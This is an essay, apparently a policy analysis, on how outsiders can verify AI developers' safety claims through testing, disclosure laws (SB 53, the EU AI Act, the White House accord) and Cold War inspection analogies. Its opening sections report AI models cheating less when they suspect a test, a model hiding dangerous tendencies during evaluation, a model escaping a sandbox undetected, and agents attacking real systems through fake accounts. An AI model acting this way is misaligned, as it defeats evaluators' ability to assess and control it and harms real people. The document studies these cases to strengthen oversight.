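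Experiments differ on whether models behave better or worse when tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small study that its author calls very tentative, gave models a task on which they could cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when its instructions included a line stating that the task measured behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that all six models it examined did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly can fail a test for reasons that have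 little to do with how it behaves elsewhere.

The same uncertainty affects the analysis of Mythos 5's attack on a real software project during AISI's July exercise. Newer models behaved better when researchers recreated the situation, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model believes the setting is artificial. That seems right, because Mythos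 5 believed that a real person was simulated.

Good behavior is harder to interpret. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency, and that a test would reveal it 80% of the time if the model behaved naturally. A clean result then lowers the chance to 5%. In the worst case, the model hides the tendency whenever it suspects a test, which is 96% of the time. The test would then reveal the tendency only about 3% of the time (4% × 80%), and a clean result would leave the chance at 19%. The actual chance after a clean result could be anywhere from 5% to 19%, and knowing how often the model suspects a test isn't enough to narrow that range.

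An honest developer's willingness to be tested can only convey what the developer knows. Volkswagen's engineers knew what was in their cars, but a developer whose model acts well only in tests may have seen nothing but good results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes. A developer who has seen only good results would submit a safe model and a dangerous one with equal confidence, so its acceptance of testing may be good evidence of its own benign intent but is almost no evidence about the model.

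### Checks against substitution

Testers can begin by confirming that the version they examined is the one customers get. Versions can differ without deceit. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that AISI tested an early Mythos Preview and later received a newer one, which solved a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that attack before. METR (2026) named the snapshot of Mythos 5.2 it had tested and noted that its published observations dated from September 23, weeks before the model's release. Testers could also record a digital fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes if the files do. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, someone with inside access, such as an embedded evaluator, would have to compare the fingerprint with the version in use.

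The comparison also has to cover safeguards. AISI ran Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off in a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can do. The model refused to try to break out in 64% of runs. When it tried, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs. These results are useful for judging the underlying model, but the version customers use, with safeguards on, might be much safer.

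Checking that the tested and released versions match would not have caught Volkswagen, because its cars had the same software in the laboratory and on the road. Unannounced tests might have caught it. An AI tester can buy access to a released model like any other customer, so the developer can't give the tester special treatment. But this works only after release, and the model may still detect the test from its content.

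Testing in real use removes the need to imitate ordinary conditions convincingly. ICCT (2020) said that measurements of passing traffic could reveal, among other things, cheating software that nobody has yet identified. For AI, Hsu and Arnesen have begun tracking the gap between their models' behavior in tests and in real work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should rely mainly on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorization instead of tests before launch. But monitoring real use raises privacy problems and may reveal a danger only after someone has been hurt.

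None of these checks deals with a developer that tests many versions and reports the best result. If each version has a 30% chance of passing a safety test, at least one of ten will pass with probability

1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.97.

A developer can truthfully report one pass while hiding nine failures. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score and suggest a limit on private variants, for example three at a time. For safety tests, developers could register each attempt with the tester before anyone knows the result, and publish the full list once the model is on sale. Agreeing to this in advance would remove the advantage of picking the best result, so an honest developer would lose little compared with one that relied on doing that.

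## When disclosure is required of everyone: California's law, the EU code and the White House accord

A developer that wants to hide its failures won't volunteer to register every test in advance, but legislators can require all developers to do so. Honest developers then can't distinguish themselves by agreeing to register, so outsiders have to judge developers by what they disclose.

The makers of the most powerful models already face several demands for disclosure. The European Union has required them to document their models since August 2025 and invites them to show compliance by signing a code of practice. California has required them to publish safety information since January 2026. In September 2026, the heads of six American companies signed an accord at the White House that has no legal force but would have been awkward to refuse.

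### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V4, at an estimated 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, used less than a tenth of that. Most of the duties fall on large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must:

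- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and then follow it
- publish a report with each new model, summarizing its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them
- send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally
- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger

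The law uses computing power only to decide who is covered, and no developer has to publish its own figure.

SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban bears more directly on intent than the reports do, because a company that advertises a safety test and quietly skips it may now be breaking the law as well as risking its reputation. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report dangers. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why.

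*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind the law. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The evidence can later inform stricter rules. Two people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services, which are among the parties it advises.

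Checking is the weaker half of this design. SB 53 requires developers to disclose whether outsiders tested a model, but doesn't require them to allow such testing. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Singer and colleagues themselves think California needs to improve its ability to evaluate models.

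New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's law closely. It takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has since passed its own law on transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

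### A hack that fell below the threshold

SB 53's first prominent test was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state concluded the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. This is unsurprising given the law's definitions. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

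Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and stricter bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual audits by outsiders. An auditor might have noticed weak containment at OpenAI before the attack, though nobody can say how likely that was.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into OpenAI anyway in August 2026 and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and of misleading the public. Scripps News' *California AG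 calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the safety claims that the lawsuit alleges were deceptive. Deception and public nuisance are much older grounds for a lawsuit than SB 53 and don't depend on it.

OpenAI gave a public account of the attack, although California's SB 53 didn't require the company to report it. That is only slight evidence of good faith, because Hugging Face could have revealed the attack anyway. Like the federal subpoenas, the lawsuit could make other developers more guarded, even though it concerns OpenAI's conduct, not its decision to disclose it. A broader duty to report would help honest companies, because competitors that stayed silent would be breaking the law.

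### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation, which includes the computing power, time and energy that training took. They give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request, so the office can learn the compute figure without competitors learning it too.

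The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act states these duties in general terms. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, adds detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that sign the safety chapter send the AI Office a framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They also agree to report incidents within set deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably fall more easily under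 the European rules than under California's.

The code also goes further than SB 53 on outside testing. Signatories must have independent evaluators examine their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
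| Compute threshold for the strictest duties | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, plus a revenue test | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, plus a revenue test | 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Compute figure | Not required | Not required | To the AI Office on request |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

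Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and impose fines. It is too early to judge how strictly the Commission will use these powers, because by early December it had held them for only four months, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

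The difference in fines could matter a great deal to a company that is thinking of lying. Suppose a false claim about a safety test would be worth $50 million to a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion. A single California penalty of $1 million wouldn't deter it even if discovery were certain. The maximum European fine would be $300 million, which makes the lie unprofitable once the chance of discovery exceeds

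50 / 300 ≈ 0.17.

These are the maximum fines for one violation. A California court might find many violations, and the company would also lose trust and perhaps face other lawsuits, as OpenAI has. Still, $1 million is a small sum for the companies SB 53 mainly applies to.

### Who signed the European code

By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's list. Google signed but complained that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets.

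Meta refused to sign the EU code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said other parts were harmful to innovation and called the copyright rules an overreach.

Meta refused to sign the code but still has to meet the Act's requirements. It must show compliance in its own way and can expect more questions from the AI Office. Signing brings greater legal certainty, which a developer with hidden aims would like as much as an honest one. So Meta's refusal is weak evidence about its intentions, and its legal objections are plausible because the code also covers copyright. Meta later gave METR access to its most capable internal models, which a company mainly afraid of scrutiny would have been unlikely to do.

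xAI's choice is a little more informative because it could pick chapters. It accepted the one with outside evaluators and incident reports, which is where a developer planning to skip precautions should have had the most to fear. But that chapter also largely repeats duties xAI already had under the Act, so accepting it cost less than it might seem.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, for OpenAI.

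The text fits on one page, followed by a page of signatures. It commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether problems get fixed.
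3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees this work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes these steps as mandatory. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports more carefully that companies "should" take them and that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They acknowledged that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but committed to them regardless.

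Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Newsweek replied that morality is perhaps the last word people associate with corporate boardrooms, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." These terms suited the administration, whose vice president said that day that it preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

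A more specific weakness is that the outside auditor reports to the company's board. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government, and each company chooses its own auditor and what the auditor sees. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the executives ignored people who were already doing something like the second layer's job. An independent board committee might have listened, but outsiders would have no way to know whether it had.

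Signing also required little of the six companies. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, pointed out that they had already adopted several of the practices. Refusing would have meant publicly snubbing a president whose administration had forced Anthropic's models off the market in June. A developer would therefore have signed whatever its intentions. Microsoft didn't sign, although it had a testing agreement with CAISI. It may not have been asked, so we can't infer much from its absence.

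The accord puts some pressure on its signatories. In CSET's terms they tied their hands, because critics can now cite the promise against a company that has no outside auditor. OpenAI presented its November program of embedded evaluators as a way of keeping that promise. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken promises to consumers as deceptive, so a company that advertised its commitment to the accord but ignored it might also run into legal trouble. But a company can keep the promise with a weak audit that nobody outside the company reads.

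### The arithmetic of compulsory testing

Take 100 developers again, 60 of them benign and 40 with hidden aims. If a law makes all of them accept a test, acceptance leaves the probability that any one of them is benign at 0.6, where it started. Only the findings can change it. Assuming that benign developers always pass, and that the test catches a developer with hidden aims with probability *p*, the probability that a developer is benign after a pass is

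0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4(1 − *p*)).

If *p* is 0.5, 20 of the 40 developers with hidden aims fail. Of the 80 that pass, 60 are benign, so a pass raises the probability that a developer is benign to 0.75. If *p* is 0.1, only four fail, and a pass raises that probability to about 0.63.

Now suppose the weak test is voluntary, and that 90% of benign developers and 60% of those with hidden aims accept it, as in the earlier invented example. Then 54 benign developers and 24 with hidden aims take the test, and about two of the 24 fail. A developer that passes has a 0.71 probability of being benign. That probability is slightly higher for a developer that passes the strong compulsory test, even though accepting a compulsory test shows nothing about a developer's aims. The strong test also catches 20 developers with hidden aims instead of two.

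| Test | Developers with hidden aims that refuse | Developers with hidden aims that fail | Probability of benign intent after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, *p* = 0.1 | 0 | 4 | 0.63 |
| Compulsory, *p* = 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Voluntary, *p* = 0.1 | 16 | about 2 | 0.71 |
| Voluntary, *p* = 0.5 | 36 | 2 | 0.96 |

The last row assumes that only 10% of developers with hidden aims accept the strong test when it is voluntary. A pass is then excellent evidence. Making the test compulsory would lower the value of a pass from 0.96 to 0.75, because the 36 developers that would have refused would have to take it, and half of them would pass.

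A customer deciding whom to trust might therefore prefer the strong test to stay voluntary. A regulator usually has more reason to make it compulsory, because when the test is voluntary, 36 developers with hidden aims go on building models that nobody has examined. Passing a voluntary test would also lose value if refusing it became risky, as refusing government testing has.

Benign developers will also sometimes fail a compulsory test through ordinary mistakes. If 10% of them do, a pass at *p* = 0.5 raises the probability that a developer is benign to 0.73 instead of 0.75. Six of the 26 developers that fail are benign, so a regulator that treated every failure as proof of deceit would be wrong about nearly a quarter of them.

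Nothing in SB 53 comes close to a test with a *p* of 0.5 for hidden aims. The developer writes the framework, runs the tests and summarizes the results. If it is lying about its precautions, the state depends on an employee, an incident or a subpoena to find out. European regulators can examine a model themselves, which gives them a better chance of catching a false safety claim. But required reports, like government tests, reveal little about what a developer plans to do later, so an observer who has read them all should still have an estimate close to 0.6 on that question.

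### What a developer can still show

A developer can still distinguish itself by doing more than the law requires. No American law requires a company to accept embedded evaluators, so Anthropic's decision to do so is voluntary. A developer could also publish the compute figure that Europe lets it disclose privately. Suppose half of benign developers volunteer for stricter scrutiny, and only a tenth of those with hidden aims do. Then 30 benign developers and four others volunteer, and volunteering raises the probability of benign intent to 0.88. Declining lowers it only to 0.45, because half of the benign developers also decline.

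Publishing a safety framework before the law requires it can also be a sign of benign intent. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, two years before SB 53 became law, when it couldn't be sure that competitors would ever have to do the same. By May 2024, 16 companies had promised such frameworks at a summit in Seoul, and publishing one had become much less remarkable. A company that published its first framework in December 2025 was only a few weeks ahead of SB 53's deadline.

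Developers can also give up exemptions. A company that could skip outside evaluation in Europe because its new model resembles an older one might invite evaluators anyway, or it might publish material that SB 53 lets it redact. An exemption is worth more to a developer with something to hide, so giving one up is some evidence of benign intent, provided that outsiders can tell the developer was entitled to it. SB 53 helps outsiders judge this by requiring companies to describe their redactions.

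Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This candid warning is weaker evidence of benign intent than it seems, because securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and a company that left one out could be sued. A cynical company would probably have included the same warning.

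### Asking to be regulated

A developer can also support a law that would bind it, as Amodei did in two essays in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he argued that disclosure had been the right policy while the risks were uncertain, because laws written too early might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. For that reason Anthropic had supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. He now thought the risks were clear enough to regulate AI more like aircraft. Under his proposal, models above a compute threshold would have to undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, within limits meant to prevent political favoritism.

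Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and promised substantial money to promote it. Amodei called these "first steps to signal our seriousness".

In November, Amodei (2026) went further with a new outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and controls on the overall pace of development. The speed limit might require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Anthropic took some steps toward following the outline without a law requiring it, "as a demonstration of our belief in these principles".

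Axios reported in December that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025, when he blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he thought harmed startups. But after the White House signing, he praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

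The accusation has a reasonable argument behind it. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a rule that costs every company $20 million a year takes 0.2% of revenue from a company earning $10 billion and 4% from one earning $500 million. A mandatory delay also helps whoever is ahead. A company with a three-month lead loses it by waiting 90 days alone, but may keep it if the law makes everyone wait. Critics can also point to Anthropic's record. It strongly supported SB 53, which requires no audits, but said of the tougher SB 1047 only that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

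A company can also support a bill at little risk if it expects the bill to fail. Suppose a developer with hidden aims would lose 20 units if a bill became law, and the bill has a 5% chance of passing. The developer's expected loss from supporting it is 1 unit, and the praise for its support may well be worth more than that. Endorsements are better evidence of benign intent when a bill is close to passing and the company's support could make the difference.

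The details of Amodei's plan fit the capture theory badly, though. Companies that want federal rules for their own protection usually ask that the rules override state laws and that following them shield the company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei rejecting both. He says federal rules should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", states should be free to go further in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. The compute threshold in the June proposal would also spare most startups, but companies just above it might still have cause to complain.

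Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points but isn't persuaded that Anthropic always acts accordingly. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when it goes against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. He is also skeptical of Amodei's "Race to the Top", the idea that a responsible leading company pulls its rivals toward better practices. As an example, Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's good practices attracted them. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates name a practice to fit in, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters to recruits. Amodei's example also shows that responsible practices attract staff to Anthropic, and by his account sometimes customers, so the company has ordinary business reasons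 to be seen supporting them.

Support for regulation has also become more common among developers. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules that would build on recent and pending state laws, according to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In September Sam Altman and Elon Musk joined Amodei in calling for slower development. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were also heading toward potentially record-breaking share offerings, although OpenAI had postponed its own. When nearly every leading developer favors regulation in general, a company's stated support reveals little about that company. Observers can learn more from the provisions each company fights to keep or remove once a bill exists.

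Regulatory capture is compatible with benign intent, since a company might sincerely want dangerous models tested and also be glad that the tests burden its rivals. If Sacks is right that the plan would help Anthropic commercially, Amodei's support for it is weaker evidence of good intentions, but not evidence of bad ones. His motives also don't determine whether the plan is good policy, because a mandatory test with a high detection probability would catch the same developers whatever its sponsor's motives.

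## Mutual inspection between the United States and the Soviet Union

The United States and the Soviet Union could inspect each other's military sites only by agreement, because no legislature could compel them to allow it. For most of the Cold War they did not agree. In September 1986 the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspection of its army exercises. Two years later American technicians measured a nuclear explosion at a Soviet test site, and Soviet technicians did the same in Nevada. This pair of tests, the Joint Verification Experiment, is one of Brundage's inspirations for trying similar arrangements with AI.

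### The quarrel over 150 kilotons

The two governments signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to a *yield*, or explosive energy, of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not ratify it for 16 years, but both countries said they were observing the limit.

Each side estimated the other's yields from seismic waves. Seismologists measured an explosion's magnitude and converted it to a yield with a formula:

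magnitude = *A* + *B* × log(yield) + a correction for the test site.

American seismologists had worked out *A* and *B* from tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic wave. The rock under the main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits waves better, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. The error could be large. In 1965, the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska.

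van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe how this became a diplomatic dispute. In 1976 the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit. Its scientific panel agreed the next year that the estimates needed correcting, but it chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any Soviet test. Because the scale is logarithmic, half a correction removes only the square root of the error. If Kazakhstan had needed the same correction as Alaska, a factor of 3.75, a legal 150-kiloton test would still have looked like one of 290 kilotons.

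From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Even with the best correction, a few Soviet tests appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, but about half of tests conducted right at the limit will produce readings above it.

American officials also complained that seismic estimates were accurate only to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings for a test at the 150-kiloton limit would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If the United States made accusations only over readings that a legal test would produce at most one time in 40, it would have to ignore any reading below 300 kilotons. It would then catch a single 200-kiloton test only 13% of the time. With a method accurate to within a factor of 1.3, it could accuse at 195 kilotons and would catch the same test 57% of the time. Better measurement would therefore make small violations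 much riskier. Large violations were already risky, since the United States would catch a 300-kiloton test half the time even with the less accurate method.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, called verification political as well as technical, because people who disagree about Soviet motives or the value of a treaty will also disagree about how closely to check compliance. Van der Vink directed that study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wanted a complete test ban, so neither was a neutral observer.

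### Two ways to measure an explosion

The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yield of Soviet nuclear tests on site with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how quickly it shortens. A formula based on earlier American tests converts this speed into a yield. The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. Near the 150-kiloton limit, however, an error of one meter in the distance between the holes could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

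The Soviet government preferred distant seismometers, which don't require anyone to visit the site. CORRTEX is the more intrusive method, as the physicist Lamb acknowledged, and instruments so close to a bomb might reveal something about its design. It also wasn't clearly better. van der Vink and Paine quote the congressional study's conclusion that well-calibrated seismic methods would do about as well. Seismologists could also combine several kinds of wave. Three independent estimates, each accurate to within a factor of 2, together give

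2<sup>1/√3</sup> ≈ 1.5.

Seismometers inside the Soviet Union and a few explosions of known size would have reduced the error further.

### The tests in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk

In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods on one explosion in each country. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the United States wanted to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX.

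The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* described the preparations. Each side gave the other the yields and geology of five earlier tests, along with rock samples from its site. Forty-five Soviet personnel worked in Nevada under a 105-page agreement. Americans needed an invitation to enter the Soviet trailer camp, and a fence with signs warning that deadly force was authorized protected the cables between the Soviet instruments and the bomb. Both sides could search baggage. At Semipalatinsk in July, Soviet inspectors found tools, wire, and soil and rock samples in crates that three Americans had packed. The State Department attributed this to a misunderstanding but did not send the three back.

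In the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2007), Wade, a senior official at the US Department of Energy, recalled that drilling was another difficulty. CORRTEX required a perfectly straight hole, and the Soviet side warned that it couldn't drill one. Its attempt produced a crooked hole. The Americans then offered to bring their own rig. Wade expected this to end the project, but the Soviet government agreed, and American military transports flew the equipment into Soviet Central Asia with Soviet navigators on board. Wade also said that both delegations included intelligence officers.

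The Nevada test took place on August 17, 1988. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured it at about 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that Soviet seismic measurements, which the Americans considered unreliable, had put it at 140, as planned. If 140 was correct, the CORRTEX readings were 11% and 16% too high, well within the method's margin of error. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty. It was probably right, but the US government had spent years treating similar readings from Soviet tests as signs of cheating.

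The Soviet test followed on September 14. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, estimated its yield at 118 kilotons from four seismic stations up to 750 kilometers away. The US government refused to publish the Soviet yields it had received, even though a Soviet minister had reportedly said it could. van der Vink and Paine point out that the figures would have helped outsiders judge how accurate seismology was.

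In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling Soviet violations "likely" and wrote instead that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. In June the two governments signed new rules allowing measurements at the shaft for tests above 50 kilotons. The Senate unanimously consented to the treaty on September 25, and it came into force in December.

### What each side revealed by agreeing

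The Soviet Union's agreement to the experiment was fairly good evidence that it had kept to the treaty at Semipalatinsk. A Soviet explosion of known size would let American seismologists correct their formula for estimating the size of tests there, and they already had recordings of those tests since 1976. A government that had often broken the limit would have been helping its accuser to prove it. The size of the explosion itself showed nothing about earlier tests, because the host chose its own bomb and could easily stay under the limit once. Nor was the agreement evidence about other weapons, since the Soviet Union was secretly developing biological ones at the time.

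The American decision is harder to interpret. CORRTEX works only if someone has drilled a hole beside the bomb in advance, so it can't detect a secret test and would be useless for enforcing a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine argue that American officials promoted it partly for that reason. They quote Frank Gaffney, who wrote in 1988, just after leaving the Pentagon, that some in government regarded the method's limitations "as virtues". They also note that the United States proposed a seismic station inside the Soviet Union in 1979, then decided it couldn't supply the equipment after the Soviet government agreed. In 1987 the White House rejected a plan for 12 more stations while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

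If this account is right, American officials accepted one kind of openness partly to avoid another. They said openly that they wanted to keep testing, and the White House repeated this on the day of the Nevada explosion. But an observer would have been wrong to take the invitation to Soviet scientists as a sign that the United States wanted to end testing.

### Inspecting armies in the field

The Stockholm Document of September 1986 dealt with the fear that an army exercise might be cover for a surprise attack. Thirty-five countries adopted it, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe, and it applied from the Atlantic to the Urals. It replaced much weaker rules from the Helsinki Final Act of 1975.

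| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | If the host chooses to invite them | Compulsory from 17,000 troops |
| Inspection on demand | None | Up to three a year in each country |

Landings from the sea and parachute drops had lower thresholds, of 3,000 troops for notice and 5,000 for observers. Countries also had to publish a calendar of the next year's exercises.

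A country that doubted whether another was following these rules could demand an inspection, and the other had no right to refuse. Up to four inspectors could arrive within 36 hours of the request and stay for 48 hours, working from the ground, the air or both. They could not enter sensitive sites such as military installations. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country.

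Three visits a year would be too few to check every exercise in a country as large as the Soviet Union, but inspectors didn't have to choose at random. Preparations for an invasion are hard to hide from satellites, so a worried government could save its inspection for an exercise that looked suspicious. The ban on refusals also made a refusal much more informative, because a government that turned inspectors away from a large troop concentration would have been breaking its word when others most feared an attack.

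American officers carried out the first inspection near Minsk in August 1987 and found that the Soviet exercise matched its announcement. Inspections over the next few years generally had the same result. A government planning an attack would hardly have announced the exercise accurately and then waited for inspectors, so these findings were good evidence about the exercises they covered, but little evidence about what the same army might do a year later.

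The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 extended the idea to whole countries. President Eisenhower had proposed something similar in 1955, but the Soviet government had rejected it as spying. Under the treaty, which came into force in 2002, members could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory at short notice, with cameras just sharp enough to tell a tank from a truck, and any member could obtain the pictures. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia and was using its own flights to photograph American infrastructure. Russia left in December 2021, after other members declined to promise not to share their pictures with the United States.

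### Transparency against security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) tries to explain why rivals seldom agree to arms control, even though an arms race costs both of them a great deal. It argues that fear of cheating isn't enough of an explanation, because a country could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. But inspectors who can find hidden weapons may also learn how to attack the place they are inspecting. An agreement therefore needs to allow enough access to reveal cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

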